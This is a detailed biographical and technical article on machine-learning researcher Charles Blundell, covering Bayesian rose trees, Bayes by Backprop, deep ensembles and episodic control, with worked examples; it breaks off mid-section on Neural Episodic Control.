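# Charles Blundell: Research Career from the Gatsby Unit to Google DeepMind

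## Doctoral work at the Gatsby Unit and the move to DeepMind

Charles Blundell is a machine-learning researcher. He did his PhD at University College London (UCL) under Yee Whye Teh, a specialist in Bayesian machine learning, and had joined the London AI company DeepMind by 2013. The *People* page of Teh's current research group at the University of Oxford lists Blundell as research director at Google DeepMind. A bibliographic database entry, *Charles Blundell*, includes at least 64 papers from between 2010 and 2024. The early ones are mostly about clustering, which means sorting data into groups that nobody has labelled in advance. His papers after the move to DeepMind are about neural networks. They cover how to measure the uncertainty in a network's predictions, how game-playing agents can use memory and explore, and later how to train networks to carry out classical algorithms.

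### The Gatsby Unit and some vocabulary

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit opened at UCL in 1998 to build models of how the brain computes. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which funds the unit, says on its *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* page that the unit has about 50 people and runs a four-year PhD programme in computational neuroscience and machine learning. Blundell's papers from his PhD years are mostly about machine learning. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, another of Teh's PhD students, later worked with Blundell on uncertainty in neural networks.

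Blundell's doctoral papers are Bayesian. Zoubin Ghahramani, in *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling*, describes the Bayesian approach as using the rules of probability to make predictions, compare models and learn from data. A modeller starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible explanations before the data are seen, and then uses the data to revise those probabilities, giving the posterior.

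The marginal likelihood is the probability a model gives to the data after averaging over its unknown parameters. Nearly all of the doctoral work depends on this quantity. For example, suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question and all say yes. A model with one group has one unknown rate of saying yes. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average probability of three yeses is 1/4. A model that puts the third person in a separate group, with a separate unknown rate, gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The one-group model has the higher marginal likelihood because averaging over the unknown rates already penalizes the extra group, without a separate penalty for complexity.

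Some of the papers use Bayesian nonparametric models, whose complexity, such as the number of clusters, can grow with the data. Blundell's later work involves neural networks, whose weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward, usually by trial and error.

### Bayesian rose trees

Hierarchical clustering arranges items as the leaves of a tree, where each branching point groups everything below it into a cluster. Most methods build the tree by merging two clusters at a time, so every branching point has exactly two children. Blundell, Teh and Heller (2010), in *Bayesian Rose Trees*, objected that few real hierarchies look like that. If fifteen items are all alike, a binary tree cannot show them as fifteen siblings. It has to split them off one at a time, into fourteen nested clusters, and readers may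 mistake that order for a finding.

Their solution was to let a node have any number of children, a structure functional programmers call a rose tree. The binary method they wanted to fix was Bayesian hierarchical clustering, which the third author, Katherine Heller, had published with Ghahramani in 2005.

The model treats a tree as a set of permitted ways to divide up the data. Start at the root. Either all the items below it form one cluster, or they divide among the root's children, and the same choice then arises at each child. Any division that this procedure can reach is a partition consistent with the tree. The probability of the data $D$ under a tree $T$ follows the same steps:

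$$p(D|T) = \pi_T f(D) + (1-\pi_T)\prod_i p(D_i|T_i)$$

Here $f(D)$ is the marginal likelihood of all the items as a single cluster, and $\pi_T$ is the prior probability of keeping them together at that node. The product runs over the children $T_i$, each with its own part $D_i$ of the data. A large tree can permit a very large number of partitions, but the recursion sums over all of them by visiting each node once.

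That leaves $\pi_T$ to choose, and the choice is the real idea of the paper:

$$\pi_T = 1-(1-\gamma)^{n_T-1}$$

where $n_T$ is the number of children and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A node with two children gets $\pi_T = \gamma$, which is one of the two rules in the 2005 method. Nodes with more children get more. At $\gamma = 0.5$, three children give 0.75 and four give 0.875.

The paper motivates the formula with an example in which three items, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are alike and a fourth, $d$, is different. A binary tree has to join $a$ and $b$, then add $c$, then add $d$. The rose tree puts $a$, $b$ and $c$ side by side under one node and then adds $d$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two trees assign the following prior probabilities to partitions, where a bar separates clusters.

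| Partition | Binary cascade | Rose tree |
|---|---|---|
| a b c d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a b c \| d | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| a b \| c \| d | 0.125 | not permitted |
| a \| b \| c \| d | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The rose tree drops the partition that separates $c$ from $a$ and $b$, and the 0.125 that belonged to it moves to the partition that keeps the three together. Everything else is equal, so subtracting one tree's marginal likelihood from the other's leaves a single term:

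$$p(D|\text{rose}) - p(D|\text{binary}) = 0.125\,\big[f(abc) - f(ab)f(c)\big]\,f(d)$$

The bracket is the comparison from the three-yeses example, 1/4 against 1/6. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are alike, it is positive and the rose tree has the higher likelihood. If $c$ differs from the other two, the bracket can be negative and the cascade has the higher likelihood, so the formula still allows binary structure where the data support it. In a longer book chapter, *Discovering Non-binary Hierarchical Structures with Bayesian Rose Trees*, Blundell, Teh and Heller proved more generally that collapsing any subtree of indistinguishable items into one node raises the likelihood.

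Rose trees differed from the earlier binary trees in purpose as well as shape. The standard Bayesian nonparametric model for clustering, the Dirichlet process mixture, averages over every possible partition of the data, and Heller and Ghahramani had offered one version of their binary tree as an easily computed lower bound on that average. A rose tree permits no more partitions than a matching binary tree, and usually far fewer, so its bound can never be tighter. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged this but wanted fewer partitions, because they thought a simpler model should be preferred when nothing in the data calls for a more complex one.

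Finding the best tree outright is hopeless for all but tiny data sets, because the number of rose trees grows faster than exponentially with the number of items. The algorithm instead starts with every item as its own tree and merges two trees at a time until one remains. Say one tree has children $a$, $b$, $c$ and the other has children $d$, $e$. There are three ways to merge them:

- A join makes a new root with the two old trees as its children, which suits groups that are related but distinct.
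- An absorb makes one tree an extra child of the other, so the new root has children $a$, $b$, $c$ and the whole of the second tree. The algorithm tries this in both directions.
- A collapse discards both old roots and puts $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ side by side, which suits groups with nothing to tell them apart.

At each step, the algorithm chooses the pair of trees and the type of merge with the highest ratio of the merged tree's marginal likelihood to the product of the two separate trees' marginal likelihoods. Joins and absorbs can produce every rose tree, but allowing collapses as well led to better trees in practice. The running time grows as $n^2 \log n$ in the number of items, excluding the cost of computing $f$.

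The search is greedy and never undoes a merge. To test how much this affects the results, Blundell and colleagues generated 100 data sets at each size from two to eight items and compared the greedy result with an exhaustive search. At eight items, the algorithm found the best tree 70% of the time. This is encouraging, but the data came from the rose tree model, and eight items is very few. Exhaustive search cannot be used to check how well the algorithm does on a hundred items.

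### How much the rose trees gained

The clearest result comes from a synthetic data set with three groups of 15 similar items. Both methods recovered the groups, but the binary tree permitted 3,391 partitions and the rose tree 11. These counts follow if each tree pairs two of the groups and then adds the third. A cascade of 15 items permits 15 partitions and a flat node permits two, all together or all apart, so the totals are 1 + 15 × (1 + 15 × 15) = 3,391 and 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 11. Joining all three flat groups directly at the root would have given nine. So the rose tree apparently still contains one pairing that the symmetrical design of the data doesn't justify.

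The most important comparison of fit is with the binary method that holds $\pi_T$ constant at $\gamma$, since it is the most similar. The table gives log marginal likelihoods from the 2010 paper and the later chapter, for 48 items in the toy set and 120 in each of the other sets. Values nearer zero are better.

| Data set | Binary, 2010 | Rose, 2010 | Binary, chapter | Rose, chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
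| Toy | −169 | −166 | −168 | −166 |
| Spam e-mail | −2000 | −1991 | −1980 | −1973 |
| Digits 0, 2 and 4 | −3759 | −3748 | −3711 | −3702 |
| All ten digits | −3966 | −3954 | −3891 | −3888 |
| Newsgroup posts | −10833 | −10827 | −10606 | −10645 |

In 2010 rose trees scored higher than Bayesian hierarchical clustering on all five data sets, but never by more than 12 log units, or a tenth of a unit per item. Their lead of 6 on newsgroups was small compared with the standard errors of about 105. In the chapter, that lead became a deficit of 39, with standard errors around 60. Blundell and colleagues still wrote in the chapter's discussion that rose trees beat Bayesian hierarchical clustering on every data set, which their newsgroups figures contradict. The other binary method, tied to the Dirichlet process, was well behind throughout (−2354 on spam e-mail in 2010, for instance).

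Rose trees reduced the number of partitions much more than they improved the fit. On the ten digits, the binary tree permitted about $10^{17}$ partitions and the rose tree about $10^8$. The chapter also reports a control in which rose trees had $\pi_T$ held constant at $\gamma$. These fitted worse than the binary method on four of the five data sets and needed nearly as many partitions. Allowing nodes to have many children therefore does little by itself, and most of the benefit comes from the formula for $\pi_T$.

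Rose trees are simpler than the trees from the closest binary method, but they predicted missing data about equally well. When Blundell and colleagues hid 10% of the entries and used each method to fill them in, both scored −1114 on newsgroups. On the ten digits, rose trees scored −370 and the binary method scored −369. The main argument for rose trees over that method is that they are easier for people to read.

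Blundell and colleagues compared a binary tree and a rose tree on a psychology data set that describes 60 everyday objects by 100 attributes, such as having legs or being cute. The rose tree permitted only 1,441 partitions, compared with 908,188,506 for the binary tree, and had a slightly better log likelihood (−1258 against −1266). However, it separated lions and tigers from all the other animals. Blundell and colleagues traced this to the attributes for ferocity and roaring, which no other animal in the list had. When they removed those two attributes and "lives in the wilderness", the rose tree grouped lions and tigers with the other animals.

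Rose trees fit the data much better than binary trees in only one experiment, on points scattered along two interlaced waves. The experiment used a Gaussian process, a flexible model of a curve, for each cluster. A single Gaussian process scored −1037, a binary tree scored −801 with 149 clusters, and a rose tree scored 59 with three clusters, one for each wave and a root covering both. The running time grew as $n^5 \log n$. The researchers tested the method on one synthetic data set and called it a proof of concept.

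### Genes, conversations and social networks

The other doctoral papers also infer a partition, but of different kinds of items. *Modelling Genetic Variations with Fragmentation-Coagulation Processes* (Teh, Blundell and Elliott, 2011) groups DNA sequences from many people into clusters that split and merge along the chromosome. On 320 genes from 47 people, its model filled in missing variants more accurately than two leading programs, fastPHASE and BEAGLE.

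In *Modelling Reciprocating Relationships with Hawkes Processes*, Blundell, Heller and Beck (2012) inferred social groups from who responds to whom in e-mails, conversations and military disputes. They used Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an e-mail makes a reply more likely. On all 13 data sets, their model predicted the last tenth of the record better than models without reciprocity or without groups.

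The 2012 model found the groups by extending the Infinite Relational Model, a Bayesian nonparametric method that divides the members of a network into communities without a preset number. That method produces a flat list of communities, and its usual inference is slow because it improves the division through many small random changes. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Community Discovery*, Blundell and Teh (2013) instead arranged the communities in a rose tree, which they built in a single greedy pass.

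The recursion carries over almost unchanged. Data about a network consist of ties between pairs of people, so the model needs one marginal likelihood, $f$, for the ties inside a community and another, $g$, for the ties between communities. At each node either everyone below belongs to one community, and $f$ accounts for all their ties, or the group divides:

$$p(D_T|T) = \pi_T f(D_T) + (1-\pi_T)\,g(D_T^{\text{between}})\prod_i p(D_i|T_i)$$

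The new factor $g$ covers links between different children of the node. The algorithm uses joins and absorbs but not collapses, and breaks tied scores at random, which can produce different trees. Blundell and Teh therefore ran it 50 times, displayed the most likely tree, and averaged all 50 for prediction. Anyone rebuilding the method should check the formulas, because the paper cites the 2010 rule for $\pi_T$ but prints the exponent as the number of children, without subtracting one. The reported settings also give links within and between communities the same prior, although according to the text, the prior should favor denser links within communities.

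For the speed test, they took the 234 best-connected authors in the co-authorship network of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hid some of the ties and predicted them. The versions that do not merge groups with no ties between them needed about 10 seconds to predict as well as the Infinite Relational Model did after about 1,000. Both programs were written in C, which makes the comparison fairer than many of its kind, but it covers only one network. The new method's worst-case time grows as $n^2 \log n$ in the number of people and does not depend on the number of communities, whereas the older model's time per step grows with the square of the number of communities.

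The method was more accurate than the Infinite Relational Model, about as accurate as an older latent-factor model, and less accurate than Infinite Latent Attributes, a 2012 rival. Blundell and Teh wanted good results quickly and had not expected a simpler model to predict best. Variants restricted to binary trees tended to predict slightly better because they average over more partitions, but the rose trees were easier to interpret. The clustering experiments had shown the same trade-off. On the full network of 2,864 authors, even the rose tree had 646 internal nodes, and they had to prune it to display it.

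### From UCL to DeepMind

The affiliations on these papers date Blundell's move to within about a year. The Hawkes process paper, for a conference in December 2012, lists Blundell at the Gatsby Unit. The community discovery paper, for the same conference in December 2013, lists Blundell at DeepMind Technologies, with a DeepMind e-mail address, and Teh at Oxford. According to a footnote, part of the work was done at the Gatsby Unit. A speaker's biography at Imperial College London dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to January 2014, so Blundell joined while DeepMind was still an independent start-up.

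Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had spent part of 2009 and 2010 at the Gatsby Unit during a research fellowship, according to the curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. Blundell was working there at the time; the slides of a talk on rose trees by Blundell, Heller and Teh (2010) are dated May 2010.

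## Estimating uncertainty in neural networks

Training a neural network normally produces one value for each weight. In a large network, many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. These settings make similar predictions near the data but can make very different ones elsewhere. A network with fixed weights uses only one of these settings, so its output doesn't show that the others would give different predictions. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits can only label an image as one of the ten digits, and if someone gives it the letter A, it may put nearly all its probability on 4.

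One remedy, suggested by Blundell's doctoral work, is to keep a posterior over the possible explanations, in this case settings of the weights, and average their predictions. The recursion behind the rose trees computed this kind of sum exactly, but no comparable shortcut exists for a network with a million weights. At DeepMind, Blundell worked on one method that approximates the posterior and another that trains several ordinary networks and measures how much their predictions differ.

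### Bayes by Backprop

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell and his Google DeepMind colleagues Julien Cornebise, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Daan Wierstra replaced each weight's single value with a bell curve of possible values. They named the method Bayes by Backprop, after backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how a small change in each weight would change a network's error.

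A bell curve has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so the method has twice as many numbers to train. Write $\theta$ for all of them and $q(w|\theta)$ for the distribution they define over the weights. Training tries to bring $q$ close to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over draws from $q$, of the log of $q$ divided by the other distribution. Nobody can compute the true posterior, but minimizing this divergence is equivalent to minimizing a cost with two manageable parts:

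$$\mathcal{F}(D,\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w|\theta)\,\|\,P(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w|\theta)}\big[\log P(D|w)\big]$$

The first part, the complexity cost, grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $P(w)$. The second grows as networks drawn from $q$ fit the data worse. The negative of the whole cost is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

Much of this method came from earlier work. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed the approach for neural networks in 1993, treating the training objective as the length of a compressed description, and Alex Graves extended it in 2011. Graves's gradients were biased, and Blundell and colleagues showed how to remove the bias. Their version also works with non-Gaussian priors.

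They did this with a device that other researchers had used for generative models. For each weight, the algorithm draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets

$$w = \mu + \log(1+\exp(\rho))\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\sigma$ multiplies the noise and is positive for any value of $\rho$. For example, a weight with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\rho = -3$ has a $\sigma$ of about 0.049. A noise draw of 1.5 makes the weight about 0.27, and a draw of −0.5 makes it about 0.18.

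For a given draw of noise, $w$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\rho$, so calculus applies. Let $f = \log q(w|\theta) - \log P(w) - \log P(D|w)$ be the cost at the sampled weights, and let $\alpha$ be the step size. The updates are

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}\right), \qquad \rho \leftarrow \rho - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+\exp(-\rho)} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}\right)$$

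Both updates use $\partial f/\partial w$, and ordinary backpropagation computes the data's contribution to it. In the example, the multiplier in the second update is about 0.07. If a higher $w$ would worsen the fit, the data's contribution lowers the mean. It also lowers the spread when the noise is 1.5, but raises it when the noise is negative. Over many draws, a weight that strongly affects the fit ends up with a narrow curve, while one that hardly matters keeps a wide one.

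The prior is a mixture of two bell curves, both centered on zero:

$$P(w) = \prod_j \Big[\pi\,\mathcal{N}(w_j|0,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(w_j|0,\sigma_2^2)\Big]$$

In the digit experiments, the prior's wide curve had a standard deviation between about 0.14 and 1, and its narrow curve at most 0.0025. This prior favors many weights close to zero but allows some large ones. Blundell and colleagues fixed $\pi$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ before training. When they let training adjust the prior as well, results got worse. They explained that a prior with only a few settings adapts quickly to the poor initial weights and then penalizes the weights for moving away from those values.

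### Digits, curves and mushrooms

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The main competing method was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The table gives error rates on the test images for networks with two hidden layers.

| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
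| Plain training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, single Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, two-Gaussian prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference between 1.32% and 1.36% is four images. Blundell and colleagues called the two methods comparable, and the figures don't support a stronger claim. Each training step took about twice as long as with dropout. The choice of prior mattered much more. With a single bell curve (a Gaussian) as the prior, the largest network did worse than it did with plain training.

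The learned spreads also show which weights a network can do without. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and set the lowest to zero. They used a network from the end of training, not the one in the table. Its error stayed at 1.24% with 75% of the weights removed, then rose to 1.29% at 95%, which left 120,000 of 2.4 million weights, and to 1.39% at 98%. Graves had pruned by the same ratio, but removed at most 11% of the weights, in a network a twentieth of the size.

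MNIST error rates are a poor measure of uncertainty because every test image is a digit. Blundell and colleagues tested uncertainty more directly with a regression task, fitting networks to noisy points along a wavy curve with no data in some regions. In those regions, the ordinary network reduced its predicted variance to zero and followed a single curve, while the range of predictions from Bayes by Backprop widened. The evidence is two plots of one artificial curve, which illustrate the idea more than they measure its benefit.

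The third experiment used the uncertainty to make decisions. An agent sees a mushroom's features and chooses whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of −15. Declining gives 0. The agent sees only the result of the action it chose, so it has to explore, which means trying an action to learn about it even when another currently looks better. Eating once isn't enough, because a poisonous mushroom gives the same reward as an edible one half the time.

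The agent explored by Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent repeatedly draws a set of weights from the posterior, takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights, observes the result and updates the posterior. (In the paper's version for neural networks, the agent minimizes expected reward, which is evidently a slip.) While the posterior is wide, different draws favor different actions, so the agent tries them, and its choices become more consistent as the posterior narrows. In the experiment, the agent averaged two draws per decision.

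Blundell and colleagues compared the Thompson agent with agents that chose at random 0%, 1% or 5% of the time and otherwise took the action with the best predicted reward. The agent that made no random choices ate nothing for about 1,000 steps, then suddenly began eating. The 5% agent explored too much. Half of its random choices were to eat, so it kept eating at least 2.5% of the poisonous mushrooms however much it had learned. The Thompson agent tried both options from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. The comparison used one data set, five runs and simple alternatives to the Thompson agent.

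Two years later, in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals extended Bayes by Backprop to networks that process text one word at a time. The usual measure for such models is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. On a standard collection of English text, their network scored 75.5, against 82.1 for the same network with dropout. Adjusting the weights to each batch of data brought the score to 74.8 or lower. They also tested uncertainty by feeding the models the test text backwards, which should make predictions less certain. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose by about 0.67 units per word with Bayes by Backprop and by less than 0.62 with dropout.

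### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Blundell, describes a method that trains several networks, usually five, instead of using a distribution over weights. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and their predicted probabilities are averaged. Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy, and the three tested them as a measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Blundell's fellow student under Teh, led the work, which appeared at the NIPS conference in 2017.

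Each network in a deep ensemble must itself predict probabilities, and the training score has to reward honest ones. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The log of the probability given to the actual outcome is one example. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% averages −0.61, while one who says 99% averages −1.39, because the dry days are so costly. Most classifiers already train on this rule. For numerical predictions, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output a mean and a variance, and minimized

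$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The second term penalizes a network for making a large error while predicting a small variance. The first term penalizes large predicted variances, so a network cannot minimize the loss by always predicting a large variance.

With $M$ networks, the combined mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the separate means, and the combined variance is

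$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\big(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\big) - \mu_*^2$$

If three networks predict 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 0.5, the combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is 15.5/3 − 4, or about 1.17. The predicted noise in the data contributes 0.5 of this, and the differences between the three predictions contribute the other 0.67. If all three networks predicted 2, the combined variance would be 0.5.

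Each network trained on all the data. Giving each a different random sample, a common way to make ensembles diverse, made the results worse because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Adversarial training, an optional step, adds inputs altered slightly in the direction that most increases the error. It helped on MNIST, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

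On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five combined misclassified 19.1%, and ten combined misclassified 18.7%. On ten regression data sets, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles generally matched or beat two approximate Bayesian methods on the log score, but sometimes had larger average errors. One of those methods, Monte Carlo dropout, leaves dropout on at prediction time and treats the varying outputs as draws from a posterior. The comparison did not include Bayes by Backprop.

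To test how ensembles handle unfamiliar inputs, Blundell and his colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same image format. As they added networks to the ensemble, its predictions for letters became much more spread out across the ten digits. Monte Carlo dropout still assigned some letters to a digit with near certainty. The predictions of the ensemble's networks differed least for the letter I, which looks like a 1. The results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, and for ensembles trained only on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other categories.

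They also mixed digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a chosen level of confidence. Deep ensembles were much more accurate on this test than Monte Carlo dropout, which made mistakes even at high confidence thresholds. This test is more useful in practice, because a system can hand the cases it is likely to get wrong to a person only if its confidence is lower on those cases.

### Cost, understated uncertainty and the Bayesian label

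Bayes by Backprop takes less computation to train than a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, estimate that variational methods, which include Bayes by Backprop, take about twice as much computation to train as a single network. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run, and five times the storage, though the networks can train in parallel. Averaging over several draws of the weights also multiplies the computation Bayes by Backprop needs for prediction. Fortunato and colleagues avoided this by using only the mean weights instead of averaging, and the predictions were about as good.

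Variational methods tend to understate uncertainty because the KL divergence penalizes $q$ heavily for covering settings that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for missing settings that it allows. If a posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a bell curve that matches one peak exactly has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69, despite ignoring half the probability. A curve wide enough for both peaks also covers the gap between them, so its divergence can be far larger. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues warned that understating uncertainty could make an agent stop exploring too early, though they did not see this in the mushroom task.

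Neural networks have many such peaks. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of deep ensembles mainly to this, since networks with different starting weights tend to end up at different peaks. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) added a Bayesian approximation around each peak and tested the result on two image sets, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules. The addition helped single networks, but with 10 or 20 members, plain ensembles generally predicted better on familiar data. The Bayesian ensembles did slightly better on unfamiliar data, though this often came with worse predictions on familiar data.

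Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described deep ensembles as "non-Bayesian" and hoped their work would draw attention to such methods. Others have since tried to give deep ensembles a Bayesian interpretation. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats the ensemble as a crude approximation to the posterior, with all the probability on a few points. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023), Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues derived deep ensembles and variational Bayesian methods from one optimization problem over probability distributions. They also used the theory to design new ensembles, whose members interact during training, with a guarantee of convergence. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, argues that an ordinary deep ensemble does not approach the true posterior however many networks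 it has. It adds that ensembles with such guarantees have not outperformed ordinary ones.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go furthest and argue that deep ensembles are exactly Bayesian. They estimate the prior from the data, a practice known as empirical Bayes. The prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood puts all its probability on the best-fitting networks. Those networks fit the data equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. Averaging over the posterior is then the same as averaging the ensemble.

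The proof assumes that every member reaches the best possible fit, which real training may not achieve. More importantly, a single best-fitting network also satisfies the theorem's conditions, even though it involves no disagreement between members. The result justifies the label but doesn't explain why five networks estimate uncertainty better than one. The account based on different peaks explains more of that difference, whichever label one prefers.

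### Current use and language models

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning, and rate variational networks one level lower, both on calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy) and on handling unfamiliar inputs. They add that the ensembles' lead narrows once each member is well calibrated, and that comparisons should account for the extra computing that ensembles need. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also ranks deep ensembles among the top methods, but notes that they have been criticized for weak theory and heavy memory use.

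Researchers still use Bayes by Backprop as a practical form of variational inference. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compares the two approaches in models of the forces between atoms. In these models, Bayes by Backprop is usually combined with later techniques that reduce noise in its gradients.

Both methods are harder to apply to large language models. Training even one model is expensive, and different sentences can express the same answer, so uncertainty about the next word is not the same as uncertainty about the facts. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one approach that samples several answers from a single model, groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread across groups. They consider most current measures of this kind to be heuristic.

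Bayesian methods need less computation when they treat only a small part of the model as uncertain. Developers often adapt a language model by training a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, instead of the whole network. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method called BLoB that learns both the means and the spreads of adapter weights during this training, much as Bayes by Backprop does for a whole network. Another method, Training-Free Bayesianization, adds uncertainty to a finished adapter without retraining.

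Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that ensembles of adapters on one partly trained model have a drawback, because their members disagree far less than separately trained models do. According to the fitted formula, models that shared the first half of their training lost about 63% of the disagreement, even if all the weights were still trained afterwards. Using adapters reduced the remaining disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The study did not test BLoB, but Bayesian adapters also rely on a single pretrained model.

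Disagreement between ensemble members has a more basic limit, since it cannot reveal an error they all share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated both the disagreement and the shared error across several families of models. Their fitted exponents imply 17% to 37% less disagreement in models ten times larger, but the shared error fell faster in each family. Deep ensembles should therefore reveal a growing share of what language models don't know, although the size of the trend depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is in principle. Most of the ensembles still predicted less accurately than one larger model on the same budget.

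## Memory and exploration in reinforcement learning

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 Atari video games from screen pixels and matched people on many of them. But it needed more than 200 hours of play to reach scores that a person reaches in about two hours. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) tried to close this gap in *Neural Episodic Control*. DQN could also fail to learn at all where rewards were rare. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that it found no reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play.

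From 2016, Blundell worked on exploration and episodic memory in reinforcement learning. Better exploration helped agents find rewards, and episodic memory, a store of specific past situations and their outcomes, helped them learn faster from those rewards.

### Repeating what worked

DQN estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, because a large change for one situation would spoil the estimates for others. A reward is also slow to affect the estimates for earlier actions, since each update passes it back by only one action. An agent that finds a winning sequence by chance may therefore take a long time to repeat it.

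In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed episodic control, a faster way to learn based on the role of the brain's hippocampus in memory. The agent records what it did when things went well and does it again. In *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), Blundell, Uria and colleagues built such an agent around a table that holds the highest total reward that has ever followed each action in each situation. In a situation it has met before, the agent takes the action with the highest entry. In a new situation, it averages the entries of the most similar situations (11 in the Atari experiments).

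The values in this table can never decrease, so the agent takes too many risks when outcomes depend on luck. If a slot machine once paid $1,000, the table would value it at $1,000 forever. Atari games involve very little luck, and on the five games tested, between 10% and 60% of the agent's situations and actions were exact repeats. The agent initially learned faster than the other algorithms on all five games, but some of them later overtook it on *Q\*bert* and *River Raid*.

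Episodic control also worked in three 3D environments where less than 0.1% of situations were exact repeats, by averaging over similar situations. On one task, collecting apples while avoiding lemons, it needed under 3 million frames to reach a score that took A3C, a leading agent of the time, over 40 million.

### Neural Episodic Control

The 2016 agent measured similarity mostly from pixels compressed in a fixed, random way. This works badly when the right move depends on a few pixels. Two *Pong* screens that differ only in the ball's position look almost identical but may call for opposite moves. Alexander Pritzel and colleagues, with Blundell as last author, instead trained a network to measure which situations are alike. Pritzel was also an author of the 2016 paper and the deep ensembles paper.

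The network turns each screen into a key $h$, a list of numbers. For each possible action the agent has a separate memory of up to 500,000 entries, and each entry pairs an earlier key $h_i$ with a value $v_i$. To estimate how good an action is now, the agent finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's memory and averages their values, giving closer ones more weight:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i)=\frac{1}{\|h-h_i\|^2+0.001}$$

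Suppose there are only three neighbors, with values 10, 4 and 20, at squared distances of 0.009, 0.019 and 0.099. Then $k$ is 100, 50 and 10, and dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. The estimate is 6.25 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 8.75. A plain average, as in the 2016 agent, would be 11.3, because the distant 20 would count as much as each of the other two. The agent computes an estimate this way for every action and takes the action with the highest one, except when it occasionally chooses at random.

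It then has to store a value for what it just did. The 2016 agent waited for the episode to end and used the total reward. The new agent adds up the rewards from the next $N$ actions and uses its own memory to estimate the rest:

$$Q^{(N)} = r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots+\gamma^{N-1} r_N+\gamma^N \times (\text{best estimate after } N \text{ actions})$$

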